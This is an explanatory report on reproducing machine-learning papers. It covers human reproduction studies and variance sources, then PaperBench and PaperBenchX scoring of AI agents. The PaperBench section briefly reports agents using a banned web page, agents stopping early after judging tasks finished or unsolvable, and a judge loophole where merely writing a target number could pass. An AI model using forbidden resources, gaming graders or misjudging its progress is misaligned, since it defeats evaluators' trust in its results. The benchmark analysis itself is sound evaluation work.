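A second model, built from decision trees, could capture effects that do not rise or fall steadily. It correctly predicted which of two papers would take less time to reproduce about 80% of the time, compared with 73% for the simpler model and 50% for guessing. In this model, longer papers took less time, perhaps because page limits force writers to omit details, though the advantage disappeared at around 35 pages. Having up to five equations per page was also associated with faster reproduction, as was having more references, up to about four per page. Papers with at least one graph per page took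 slightly longer. Reproduction times also rose for papers published since 2005, whereas publication year had no effect in the simpler model.

None of this shows that rewriting a paper would make it quicker to reproduce. Raff rated readability and difficulty himself, apparently after making many of the attempts, so a long struggle could have made a paper seem less readable or more difficult. The ratios are also imprecise. High difficulty appears to slow the work less than medium difficulty does, which is probably noise. Better data would require other people to make the same effort, and Raff calculates that 125 of them would need a combined thousand years.

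### Hours, courses and teams

Gundersen and colleagues recorded 708 hours across their 22 attempts, an average of 32 per paper. The seven papers with code and data averaged 25 hours, and the 15 with data alone averaged 35. These figures are slightly too high, because the team logged the full 40 hours whenever it abandoned a paper it could not finish in the time left. Several of the shorter attempts ended when the team found part of the code was missing, so having the code did not always mean finishing sooner.

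The team got no result for five papers. It ran out of time on three of them, so those outcomes are censored. It stopped work on the other two after 8 and 22 hours because the text did not explain enough. If more work had produced one matching experiment for each of the three censored papers, the success rate would have been 64% instead of 50%.

Time also varies greatly between people doing the same task. In *NLP Reproducibility For All*, Storks, Yu and colleagues (2023) asked 93 students to each rerun one of three language-processing papers with the authors' code. The researchers had already reproduced all three papers, which each took about two hours to set up and between half an hour and three hours to run on one GPU. The students' setup times ranged from under an hour to nearly 30 hours, and no single measure of skill explained more than 18.5% of the variation. The students were beginners,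 and experts might differ less.

Teams in the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018, are larger and have more time. The challenge grew out of graduate courses, and students still made up most of the participants in 2022, according to *ML Reproducibility Challenge 2022* (Sinha, Bleeker and colleagues, 2023). That year participants could use the authors' code and could test only some of a paper's claims. They submitted 74 reports, and the organisers accepted 45.

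One of the main contributors was a master's course at the University of Amsterdam, which Lucic, Bleeker and colleagues (2021) describe in *Reproducibility as a Mechanism for Teaching Fairness, Accountability, Confidentiality, and Transparency*. Groups of three or four students worked full-time for a month. At 40 hours a week, that is 480 to 640 hours per paper, or 12 to 16 times the limit Gundersen and colleagues set, although the total includes lectures and writing the report. Teaching assistants had read the papers in advance and met each group twice a week.

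The instructors also chose papers that a group could reimplement in a month on one GPU, with at least one public dataset. Even so, the challenge accepted only nine of the 30 reports that the groups submitted in the 2020–21 academic year. Reviewers judged the quality of the reports and could accept a careful account of a failure, so this 30% acceptance rate is not a reproduction rate. But one common reason for rejection was that students had reproduced only a fraction of the original work.

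The challenge has since become more like ordinary research. *MLRC 2026* announced it as an official NeurIPS track for papers that a journal had already accepted. Authors could submit to the journal between June 2025 and September 2026, and the organisers particularly wanted studies that tested claims in new settings. A team could easily spend most of a year on such a paper, so these studies will provide little evidence about what an expert can do in a week.

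### Computing costs that papers leave out

The cost of a reproduction has two parts:

cost = (hours worked × hourly wage) + (GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour)

A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour. Suppose the bird team's six training runs, three with the lottery and three without, took 720 GPU-hours. A second team that doesn't know whether the tickets reset would have to run both versions of the lottery, for a total of nine runs and 1,080 GPU-hours. The computing costs $2,160 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, and 40 hours of a person's work costs $2,400 at an assumed $60 an hour. The runs take five days on nine GPUs or 45 days on one, so a reproduction that needs only a week of work could last over six weeks on a single GPU.

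A team can rarely work out the computing cost before it starts. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) examined papers on large, general-purpose models from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. Only about 17% gave the number of GPUs and 24% the type. The study also surveyed authors. For 281 papers the authors could supply the GPU-hours, but 88.6% of those papers had not published the figure. (One sentence in the study says that 249 of the papers did contain it, but 249 is 88.6% of 281, so this must be the number that did not.)

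*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) also examined 240 language-processing papers that mentioned their GPUs. Only 92 (38%) gave any indication of how much computing they had used, and usually not enough to calculate GPU-hours. This omission is most serious when a paper has no code to run and time. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed checklists that authors had filled in for 10,405 conference submissions. Authors marked 30% of the submissions without code as reporting every item on computing efficiency and 21% as reporting none.

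Human reproduction rates come mostly from papers that need little computing. Storks and colleagues considered 24 papers and could accurately reproduce only three within a reasonable time on a single GPU, partly because many models took too long to train. The Amsterdam instructors screened out papers that needed too much computing before the students saw them.

### Which human figures match an agent's budget

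*What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) describes three situations for people who rerun code: limited time and no contact with the authors, ample time but no contact, and ample time with the authors available. An agent on a benchmark is normally in the first situation, while much of the evidence on human reproductions comes from the third.

| Human evidence | Time | Help | Match with an agent's budget |
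|---|---|---|---|
| Starace and colleagues | Tracked hours within four weeks | Conditions similar to the agents' | Close |
| Gundersen and colleagues | Up to 40 hours of focused work | No contact with authors | Fairly close |
| Storks and colleagues | Under 1 to nearly 30 hours of setup | Authors' code, on papers known to work | Only for reruns of working code |
| Lucic and colleagues | A month for three or four students | Teaching assistants | Poor |
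| Raff | Median of 53.5 calendar days | Letters to authors | Very poor |

Starace and colleagues designed their human baseline for comparison with AI agents. Eight people who had or were pursuing machine learning PhDs made three independent attempts at each of four papers. They worked part-time, and their recorded hours included experiments running unattended overnight. An agent's clock also runs while a model trains, so the two totals measure the same thing. Gundersen and colleagues counted only focused work, so their 40 hours could correspond to much more time on an agent's clock.

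The cut-off even determined who was ahead. An agent built on o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored higher than the humans in the early hours, when people were probably still reading the paper. The humans overtook it after 24 hours and were ahead at 36 hours.

Newer agents can finish some reproductions well within a working day. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026), agents completed all twelve runs, three on each of four papers, and each run took between 1.2 and 13 hours. Run times for the same paper typically differed by a factor of about two. Because the study covers only four papers and every run finished, it gives little indication of how long agents would need on harder papers.

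Agents also stop for different reasons from people. Time limits ended many of the human attempts, but when Salunkhe and colleagues gave agents a fixed number of GPU-hours for each paper, failed attempts used only 29% of those hours on average. More GPU-hours would do little for an agent that stops with most of them unused.

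## Why reproductions fail

A failed reproduction, such as the 89.0% reimplementation of the bird paper, can have any of four causes.

The claim itself may rest on an error, or it may hold only with particular settings or lucky random seeds. Gundersen and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Mario Lucic and others tested programs that generate images. Several papers had claimed to beat the original 2014 design, but Lucic's team found no evidence that any of the newer algorithms did so consistently.

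The paper may also leave out something a reproducer needs. Raff found that many papers gave a loss function, the formula for the error that training tries to reduce, but not its gradient, which determines how to adjust the model. He had to work out the gradients himself, and his results did not match the published ones.

Some reproductions fail because the materials have disappeared or the code no longer runs. Coakley and colleagues report that Collberg and Proebsting could run the code for only 48.3% of 601 computer science papers. Gundersen and colleagues give the rate from the same study as 32%. Neither figure measures whether the results were correct.

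Finally, the reproducer may have made a mistake, such as doubling the tickets of the photographs the model named correctly. Gundersen and colleagues accept that their programs may contain bugs, and that they may have lacked the knowledge to follow the two papers they abandoned as unclear.

The cause of the failures matters because the same success rate can describe very different situations:

observed rate = ceiling × share of reproducible papers that the reproducer gets right

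Raff's 63.5% success rate would fit two explanations equally well. Either 86% of the papers can be reproduced and the reproducer succeeds with 74% of those, or 65% can be reproduced and the reproducer succeeds with 98% of those. The reproducer would be responsible for more than half of the failures in the first case, while problems with the papers would explain nearly all of them in the second.

### What predicted success

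Raff did not record why each attempt failed, but he recorded 26 features of every paper, ten of which had a statistically significant relationship with success. About one in 20 such tests comes out significant by chance, so one of the ten could easily be a fluke. Only the weakest two, the numbers of tables and equations per page, would fail a threshold adjusted for 26 tests. The table shows the success rates for five of the other eight, and for code release, which was not significant.

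| Feature | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Reply from the authors | Reply 85% (22 of 26), no reply 4% (1 of 24) |
| Readings needed to implement the method | One 100% (45 of 45), two or three 90% (70 of 78), four or five 58% (33 of 57), six or more 19% (14 of 75) |
| Hyperparameters | Stated 72% (138 of 192), partly stated 38% (3 of 8), not stated 38% (21 of 55) |
| Pseudocode | Close to real code 82% (14 of 17), none 73% (58 of 79), ordinary 66% (67 of 102), list of steps 40% (23 of 57) |
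| Computing needed | Server 100% (3 of 3), GPU 83% (24 of 29), desktop 63% (135 of 213), cluster 0% (0 of 10) |
| Authors' code | Released 68% (92 of 136), not released 59% (70 of 119) |

Raff says that a reply from the authors was the best predictor of whether he could reproduce a paper. Most obviously, the authors may have supplied a missing detail. If so, most of the papers that he asked about and then reproduced were sound but incomplete, because an email cannot make a false result reproducible. Authors who answer questions may also write more careful papers, and those who know of a flaw may prefer not to answer. Raff suggests that a reply could also have motivated him to keep trying.

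Readability has an even stronger statistical relationship with success, but Raff rated it by how many times he had read a paper before he felt he had implemented the whole method. As with his reproduction times, a low rating could be a result of difficulty reproducing the paper as well as a cause.

The result for stated hyperparameters is more convincing, because he could check whether a paper listed them without having tried the method. It also fits the reasons he recalled for failed attempts, which were all omissions: unclear notation, missing steps, missing gradients and small unstated settings that turned out to matter a great deal. He rarely suspected that a result was false, although someone who has failed to reproduce a result is poorly placed to judge whether it is true.

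Raff reproduced 37% of the papers built around theory and 83% of the empirical ones. He reproduced 27 of the 28 papers on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, and he suspects that software libraries such as PyTorch had made that kind of work easier. This result is encouraging for tests of AI agents, which draw heavily on deep learning. But the papers he tried end in 2017, and many newer ones need a computing cluster. He never reproduced a paper that needed one.

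### Why two studies disagree about code

Gundersen and colleagues succeeded far more often with papers that came with code. Raff, who never used the released code, found no significant relationship between its release and whether he could reproduce a paper. These results are compatible because Raff's comparison tests whether authors who release code write clearer papers, while Gundersen's tests whether having the code helps.

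Raff saw reasons why releasing code might go with either higher or lower reproducibility. Authors who release code may care more about reproducibility, or they may leave details out of the text because readers can find them in the program. These effects could cancel out. His data are also consistent with a real difference. He reproduced 68% of the papers with released code and 59% of those without, and the 95% interval for the gap is about −3 to 21 percentage points. Some of that gap may exist because he excluded papers whose code he had already seen, which could remove failures only from the group with code.

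Publication year had no detectable effect either (p = 0.96, where values below 0.05 usually count as significant). Raff did not use released code, and he made all his first attempts in the 2010s, so he could use modern libraries for old methods as well as new ones. The result provides no evidence about papers published after 2017.

Unlike Raff, Gundersen and colleagues kept a record of the problems they found. They counted 69 problems of 20 types in their 22 papers, including 34 in the text, 18 in the code and 14 in the data. The data problems were the most damaging, and 13 of the 14 occurred in papers that the team could not reproduce. The team reproduced none of the five papers whose online dataset differed from the one in the article, and none of the four that did not explain how the data had been divided for training and testing.

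Problems in the code seemed almost harmless. For example, Gundersen and colleagues reproduced all four papers whose code left the random seeds unspecified. They conclude that messy or incomplete code is good enough if people can read it. Their data can't fully support this, because only papers with code can have messy code, and papers with code were usually reproduced. They also fitted a statistical model with 20 problem types to 22 papers and tested it on the same papers, so its 91% accuracy is not evidence that the pattern would hold for other papers.

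### How chance can decide the outcome

Even an exact copy of the bird method can fall outside the tolerance when run with a new seed. The three published runs have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.3 points. With a tolerance of half a point, two teams could run the same code correctly, and one might get 91.1% and report a success while the other gets 90.8% and reports a failure.

To estimate how often this would happen, let σ be the standard deviation of a single run and *s* the standard deviation of the gap between a new run and the published average of three:

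*s*² = σ² + σ²/3

With σ = 0.3, *s* is 0.35 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the gap exceeds half a point about 15% of the time. In a benchmark of 100 correct papers like this one, a perfect reproducer who ran each experiment once would fail about 15.

Tuning adds more variation. If the paper omits a hyperparameter, the second team has to search for a good value, and two careful searches can settle on different ones. Suppose this adds a separate standard deviation of 0.3 points to each team's result. The chance that an honest attempt fails is then much higher:

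| What varies between the teams | One new run | Average of three new runs |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 15% | 4% |
| Seeds and tuning | 36% | 31% |

Averaging three runs solves most of the problem when only the seeds vary, but it does little to fix problems from tuning, because all three runs use the same tuned settings.

The assumption that tuning matters about as much as the seed has some support. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) studied five tasks involving images, language and biology. They varied one source of randomness at a time, training each model 200 times per source. They also repeated the whole tuning process 20 times with each of several search methods. On average, tuning caused about as much variance as the model's random starting state, and the choice of data caused more than either. The total variance was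 roughly as large as the margins by which new papers beat the previous best results.

When a paper doesn't explain how it split its dataset, a team reproducing it has to make its own split, and the different test data can change the result. The bird paper's accuracy, measured on 5,000 test photographs, has a standard error of 0.4 points, noise that a team could avoid by using the same photographs. This may be one reason Gundersen's team could not reproduce any of the four papers that did not describe their splits.

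Results vary even more in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained the same algorithm ten times to make a simulated cheetah run, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the averages differed so much that a standard statistical test would have indicated two different algorithms (p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split this way in 126 ways, so this one split shows that a false difference can arise but doesn't show how often. The risk was real at the time, since every deep reinforcement learning paper in Henderson's review had used five seeds or fewer, according to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018).

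Implementation details also affected results. Henderson and colleagues ran three published implementations of one algorithm on the cheetah task with the same network and default settings, and got average scores of 1,939, 834 and 205. A team that writes its own implementation from the paper could score anywhere in that range, or outside it, without knowing which detail was responsible.

### Gains that vanished in fair comparisons

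As the recommender studies showed, a paper can be reproducible and still make a false claim. Suppose the bird team tried 50 settings for the lottery and only one for ordinary training. Some of the lottery's 3.3-point gain would come from the extra tuning, but a rerun would still produce the same 91.4% and 88.1%. Only a controlled comparison, with both methods tuned equally, would expose the problem.

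Researchers made many such comparisons in the late 2010s. Gundersen and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, who found that a standard older type of language network beat newer designs once they had set it up properly. Bouthillier and colleagues list three other areas where fair comparisons changed the conclusions: recommender systems, pruning (removing parts of a network to make it smaller) and metric learning (teaching a model which items are similar). In an extended study of recommender systems, simple methods beat 11 of the 12 reproducible neural models, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), which examines code released by the social network X.

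A fair comparison also requires a faithful implementation of the older method. *A Code-Level Audit of X* cites Hidasi and Czapp's finding that results change materially depending on whose implementation of the older method researchers use. These findings can't establish the rate of false claims in machine learning as a whole, because researchers tend to check areas where they already suspect a problem.

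### Data leakage

Leakage occurs when a model gets information during training that it would not have in real use, often about the test. Its score then overstates how well it would do on new data. One form is the overlap described earlier, in which 300 of the bird paper's 5,000 test photographs were also in its training set. The model might also learn from something other than the bird, such as a watermark that one photographer adds to every owl picture.

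Even a small leak can decide whether a reproduction passes. Suppose the model has memorised those 300 photographs and names 99% of them correctly. For the overall score to be 91.4%, its accuracy on the other 4,700 must be 90.9%:

0.06 × 99% + 0.94 × 90.9% ≈ 91.4%

A team that removes the duplicates should therefore expect about 90.9%, which is at the edge of a half-point tolerance, so it would fail about half the time by chance. A team that reruns the original files with the duplicates included would usually pass.

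Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan surveyed leakage in sciences that use machine learning as a tool. According to Vadaliya's *Nine ways a paper tells you it won't reproduce*, they found leakage in 294 papers across 17 disciplines. The problem is therefore widespread, but the count doesn't show what share of papers have it, and it applies more to other sciences than to machine learning research itself.

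### What audits of recent papers found

Many recent authors release code, but it is rarely complete. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues audited 100 randomly chosen empirical papers from the main track of NeurIPS 2025. They built a system, AuditOwl, in which an AI agent compares a paper's claims with its code and a second pass tries to refute the agent's findings.

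The system retrieved code for 87 of the 100 papers, but it found the code behind every result it traced for only eight. It reported 609 discrepancies, with a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 of them as medium or high severity. Most were missing code or differences between what the paper describes and what the code does, like the mirrored photographs in the bird example. It also found programming errors and serious flaws in method.

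Eleven machine learning researchers checked 120 of the findings and judged 1.7% incorrect and another 8.3% trivial. So most of the reported problems are probably real, though the check could not show how many others the system missed. The 8% figure is not a reproduction rate, which Iversen and colleagues did not measure. Someone might confirm a paper's main claim even if the code for one minor table is missing, and Gundersen's team often succeeded with incomplete code.

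The 87% figure is also higher than other estimates. Coakley and colleagues found links to code in 69% of empirical papers from five conferences in 2024. *Position* found public training code for 1,728 of 3,827 papers (45%) at ICLR, another leading conference, in 2025, and cites a separate count of 20% for three conferences in 2024. These studies sampled different papers and probably used different definitions of released code. Many of the papers *Position* examined came with training code but no trained weights, so anyone checking them has to retrain the models, and chance can affect the results.

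Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ReproRepo*, looked at what goes wrong when people try to use the code. They collected complaints that users had posted on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report problems with it. From 12,686 papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2022 and 2024 and ICLR in 2026, they found 1,149 with at least one complaint about reproducibility, and 7,553 such complaints in all. They sorted these into four types:

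- The code crashes at the start, for example because a file is missing.
- It crashes later, during training or testing.
- The setup is wrong, but nothing warns the user. The released settings might differ from those in the paper, for instance.
- The code runs to the end but gives results that disagree with the paper.

The most common type of complaint was a wrong setup that gave no warning, which made up 52% to 59% of complaints in every group of papers. Unlike a crash, a wrong setting produces an ordinary-looking score, so the user may not notice the error, and a sound paper can look false.

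Only 9% of the accepted papers had a complaint, but this is not a failure rate because complaints undercount problems. Some papers had no usable code page, and few people may have tried the rest. Users may also report only the first problem they meet, or fix it themselves without reporting it. Li and colleagues had an AI agent inspect three code pages with no complaints, and it reported 18 problems. A manual check fully supported 14 of them.

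### Tracing a failure to its cause

A complaint may also result from the user's own mistake. Li and colleagues think only a small number do, but they can rarely prove whether the user or the code was at fault. The clearest evidence of a fault in the code is a correction by its authors, and only 150 of the 7,553 complaints led to an identifiable correction.

Li and colleagues gave AI agents papers and their code, but not users' complaints about them, and asked the agents to predict what users would report. The agents could read the code but not run it. On the ICLR 2026 papers, the best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, identified essentially the same problem for 25% of complaints and a related one for another 33%. If an agent finds the same fault without having seen the complaint, the fault is probably in the materials. Failure to find it is much less informative, because some faults appear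 only when the code runs.

Another approach is to rule out some causes in advance. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) tested agents on social science papers that experts had already confirmed as reproducible (48 papers, by Li and colleagues' count). Few failures could therefore be due to missing materials or to reported numbers that the original data cannot produce. The researchers traced the remaining failures to mistakes by the agents and to papers that did not give enough detail.

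The authors can often settle the matter, as they seem to have done for Raff. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a way to make their help routine. Authors list every figure and table in the main text and state what their code should reproduce. An agent checks the code and, where possible, runs it. If any problem the agent reports passes review, the authors must respond, and the agent then reassesses the paper.

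With the original code, the team that got 89.0% on the bird paper could look for the cause by changing one thing at a time. Suppose the original code gives 91.4%, and turning off the mirrored photographs lowers this to 89.0%. Then the team's own code was probably correct, and the paper had left out a step. The paper's main claim was also exaggerated. Ordinary training scored 88.1%, so the lottery accounts for only 0.9 points of the published 3.3-point gain, and the mirroring accounts for the other 2.4.

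## What a rubric score on PaperBench measures

PaperBench, which Starace and colleagues released in April 2025, grades agents with a rubric that gives partial credit for unfinished reproductions. An agent can therefore score 40% without reproducing any of the papers in full.

Falck and colleagues compare benchmarks by how much of the original work they supply to agents. CORE-Bench, now saturated, is near the easy end, because agents run the original code and answer questions about the results. PaperBench is near the hard end, because agents get the paper and must write all the code themselves.

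### Twenty papers, with help from their authors

Starace and colleagues started with the papers that ICML, a leading machine learning conference, highlighted in 2024. They removed papers that needed more than one machine, a closed model such as GPT-4, or new data from human participants, and papers that gave too little detail to reproduce. They then wrote to 42 authors, and 20 agreed to help.

Each rubric took several weeks. Two research engineers drafted it, and one of the paper's authors then checked it and clarified points the paper left unclear. Agents receive these clarifications along with the paper, so they start with the kind of help Raff could get only by writing to authors. Because of this help and the filters, the 20 papers are probably easier to reproduce than most. Still, Starace and colleagues don't expect even the authors' own code to score 100%, since it is often incomplete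 or has bugs.

In the 2025 tests, an agent had up to 12 hours, one GPU, internet access and $1,000 of credit for OpenAI's models. It could not see the rubric or the authors' code. Ten of 646 runs used a banned web page and scored zero.

The agent had to hand in its code with a script that runs every experiment. The researchers copied both to a fresh machine and ran the script for up to 12 hours, and only the output of that run could earn credit for results. The agents' scripts ran for an average of five and a half minutes, which suggests that most left out the longer experiments.

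### How an attempt earns 40%

Each rubric is a tree. At the top is the requirement to reproduce the paper's core contributions. The branches divide this into smaller and smaller requirements, until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. The judge then marks every final item as met or not met. The items are of three types:

- *Code development*: the code contains a correct version of some part of the method.
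- *Execution*: the script successfully ran a particular step.
- *Result match*: the output agrees with a result in the paper.

Result items often test for a trend instead of an exact number. For example, one item requires that removing part of a method lowers the average score in every setting tested.

Every item and branch has a weight that reflects its importance relative to the others beside it. The score of a branch is the weighted average of the scores below it:

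branch score = Σ (weight × score) / Σ weights

A small rubric for the bird paper might have three branches, with weights of 1, 2 and 2.

| Branch | Item | Type | Weight within branch | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (weight 1) | Load the photographs and train the model | Code | 2 | 10% |
| | Finish three runs | Execution | 1 | 5% |
| | Accuracy is close to 88.1% | Result | 1 | 5% |
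| Ticket lottery (weight 2) | Double a photograph's tickets after a mistake | Code | 1 | 10% |
| | Draw photographs in proportion to their tickets | Code | 1 | 10% |
| | Finish three runs | Execution | 2 | 20% |
| Comparison (weight 2) | Calculate the difference between the methods | Code | 1 | 10% |
| | The lottery gains about three points | Result | 3 | 30% |

The first branch has 20% of the total weight. Its code item has two of the branch's four units of weight, so it is worth 10% of the total. Three hypothetical attempts show how different work can earn the same score.

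| Attempt | Items met | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All the code is correct, but the script crashes on the fresh machine | Four code items | 40% |
| Ordinary training works, but the agent runs out of time after coding the lottery | The whole first branch and two lottery code items | 40% |
| Everything runs, but the lottery gains only 0.9 points | All except the last item | 70% |

None of the three reproduces the paper's main result. The first two both score 40%, although the first produced no results and the second reproduced the accuracy of ordinary training.

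PaperBench's rubrics have between 69 and 1,963 final items per paper. Of the 8,316 items in total, 3,674 (44%) concern code, 4,076 (49%) execution and 566 (7%) results. These percentages don't account for the items' weights, which can give a result item far more influence on the score than a code item.

Starace and colleagues argue that having thousands of rubric items partly makes up for having only 20 papers. But items from the same paper are closely related, so an agent that misreads the ticket rule once could fail dozens of them. The overall score is also a plain average over papers, so the 1,963 items in the largest rubric together count the same as the 69 in the smallest.

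### Where the points came from

The best agent in the main 2025 experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and scored 21.0% across all 20 papers. (Its published scores for the individual papers average 19.8%, and PaperBench does not explain the difference.) The agent built on o1 scored 13.2%. Most models stopped early because they judged the task finished or a problem unsolvable.

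The researchers then changed the scaffold, the program that gives a model its instructions and tools. The new version prevented agents from stopping early and included instructions to work one step at a time. With it, o1's score rose to 24.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell to 16.1%, so which model scored highest depended on the scaffold.

Starace and colleagues report a standard error of 0.8 points for the Claude agent's 21.0% score, which covers only the variation between repeated runs on the same papers. The agent's scores also varied between papers, from 5% on one to 41% on another. If the 20 papers are treated as a sample of the papers an agent might face, the standard error is about 2 points.

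The scores for each type of item are more informative than the totals.

| Agent, on all 20 papers | Code | Execution | Results | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first scaffold | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 21.0% |
| o1, second scaffold | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 24.4% |

Both agents earned nearly all their points by writing code, so their scores can be used to estimate how much weight the code items have. If o1 had earned points only for code, the code items' share of the total weight would be its overall score divided by its score on those items, 24.4/43.3, or 56%. The few points it earned for execution lower this estimate slightly. An agent that wrote perfect code for every paper but never produced a result would therefore score around 50%.

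The judge is also least reliable on code. To test it, the researchers graded attempts at five papers by hand and compared their marks with those of several language models. They chose o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, which agreed with the human marks on 83% of items. Its F1 score, which penalises both wrong passes and wrong fails, was 0.94 for results but 0.72 for code, where random marking gets 0.45.

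One reason for using the judge anyway was that it cost about $66 per attempt, compared with an estimated $1,200 for 12 hours of an expert's time.

The judge also receives different files for different items. When it grades a result, it gets the script, the log and the output files, but not the rest of the code. A program that only wrote "91.4%" to a file might pass the result item, although it should fail the code items. Starace and colleagues say they cannot rule out loopholes.

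### The human baseline

Starace and colleagues hired eight current or former PhD students for their human baseline, from universities including Berkeley, Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon. All eight had to pass a technical test first. Participants were assigned to the papers they felt most confident about, with three attempts at each of four papers.

Like the agents, participants received the paper, the authors' clarifications and one GPU. Four attempts used a faster GPU because the usual kind was unavailable. Participants could not look at the authors' code, but they could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. The human score therefore measures experts working with the AI tools of the time.

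After a week, the researchers graded the three attempts at each paper and let only the best one continue, for up to four weeks in total. They also graded copies of the work saved at different times. One of the four remaining attempts ended at 24 hours, which left three papers with 48 hours of work.

On those three papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4%, compared with 26.6% for o1. The human figure is the best of three attempts, while o1's is an average over repeated runs, so the comparison favours the humans.

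The humans overtook o1 only after 24 hours, partly because o1 had stopped improving. The researchers graded its work after 1, 3, 6, 12 and 36 hours and found that it had written a lot of code in the first hour and made little progress after that.

After 48 hours, the human experts had earned 72.4% of the credit for code, 20.4% for execution and 8.9% for results. If each of the three papers counts equally, their result scores add up to 26.7%, so no single paper can have scored higher than that. By a rule like Raff's, which required reproducing 75% of a paper's claims, the experts had reproduced none of the three.

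PaperBench's 41.4% and Raff's 63.5% therefore measure different things, and the gap does not show that the PhD students were less capable than Raff. Raff counted finished reproductions and had years to work on a paper, while the students had 48 hours and earned most of their points for unfinished work.

The baseline also depends heavily on which papers the researchers picked. The Claude agent's scores on individual papers had a standard deviation of 9 points. If human scores vary about as much, an average over three papers has a standard error of about 5 points, even before allowing for differences between people.

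### Scores since 2025

The models in the 2025 tests are long out of date, and later scores mostly come from altered versions of the benchmark. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), a safety report from that December, used only ten of the 20 papers. The ten each needed less than 10 GB of outside data. Agents made one attempt and could not browse the web. GPT-5.2-Codex did better than any earlier OpenAI model, but its score on ten papers cannot be compared with scores on all 20.

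OpenAI then dropped PaperBench from its main tests of whether models could improve AI. PaperBench was not among the three such tests listed in the GPT-5.4 Thinking system card in March 2026, or in the GPT-6 Astra card that September. The newer tests include fixing real bugs in OpenAI's own experiments and speeding up the training of a small language model.

The September card does not explain why OpenAI dropped PaperBench, but it gives reasons for dropping two other tests. Models were scoring close to the maximum on one. The other contained problems that nobody could solve under the test conditions, so the highest possible score was below 100%. OpenAI discovered this only when it reviewed the questions.

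Other researchers still use all 20 papers. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, scored 29.5% with GPT-5.5. The paper also introduces AiScientist, a scaffold for long projects, which scored 30.5% with one language model and 33.7% with another. The original PaperBench scaffolds scored between 19% and 23% with the same two models, so the new scaffold added about ten points.

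| Agent | Year of test | Version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first scaffold | 2025 | All 20 papers | 21.0% |
| o1, second scaffold | 2025 | All 20 papers | 24.4% |
| o1, second scaffold | 2025 | Code items only | 43.4% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 2026 | All 20 papers, new grading setup | 29.5% |
| AiScientist, two models | 2026 | All 20 papers, new grading setup | 30.5% and 33.7% |
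| Kimi K2.5 | Not stated | Not stated | 63.5% |

GPT-5.5's five-point lead in the table over o1, which came out in 2024, is weak evidence of slow progress because the grading changed along with the model. The new setup costs about $832 for 20 papers, or $42 each, compared with $66 each for the original judge. A stricter judge or a shorter time limit could hide a large improvement.

The papers and most of their authors' code have been online since 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training. Starace and colleagues thought this had probably not affected the models they tested but could inflate later scores.

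The highest figure in the table is 63.5%, for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark scores, lists the figure without naming the version of the test. PaperBench has a cheaper version, Code-Dev, in which the judge grades only the code items and nobody runs the script. If the 63.5% comes from Code-Dev, it should be compared with o1's 43.4% on that version. If it comes from the full test, Kimi K2.5 scored far above the human baseline. Code-Dev is not a good substitute for the full test, since o1's scores on the two versions were only weakly correlated (r = 0.48).

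### Partial credit and finished reproductions

An average rubric score is a poor measure of how many papers an agent completed. Suppose an attempt counts as complete if it scores above 90%, and an agent averages 59%. The agent could have completed anywhere from none of the papers to about 65% of them. It completed none if it scored 59% on every paper, and about 65% (59/0.9) if it scored just over 90% on some papers and zero on the rest.

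*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), released in October, gives both numbers. Despite its name, it is a separate benchmark from PaperBench. Its 93 tasks cover 12 research areas, mostly in physics, engineering, chemistry and biology, with one in robotics. Each task asks an agent to reproduce one important experiment from a paper using the field's specialist software, such as a simulator for antennas or light. Time limits range from 4 to 72 hours, with a median of 7.

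For each task, Wu and colleagues also had an expert write a working solution and run it from start to finish on a clean copy of the system. This shows that the task can be done with the software and time supplied, a guarantee that PaperBench's tasks lack.

The best agent, GPT-6 Astra running in Codex, averaged a rubric score of 59.08%. It scored above 90% on 13 of the 93 tasks (13.98%, with a 95% interval of 8% to 22%). On the other 80 tasks it averaged about 53%, so its typical attempt was a half-finished reproduction.

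| Model | Average rubric score | Tasks above 90% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.1% | 13 (14.0%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.2% | 12 (12.9%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.1% | 9 (9.7%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.5% | 7 (7.5%) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.5% | 7 (7.5%) |
| GLM-5.3 | 40.8% | 7 (7.5%) |
| HY3 | 27.5% | 2 (2.2%) |

Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 each completed seven tasks, but their average scores differ by up to 12 points. Partial credit separates agents that a count of completed tasks would rank as equal. But a reader who wants to know how often an agent can reproduce an experiment unsupervised needs the count of completed tasks.

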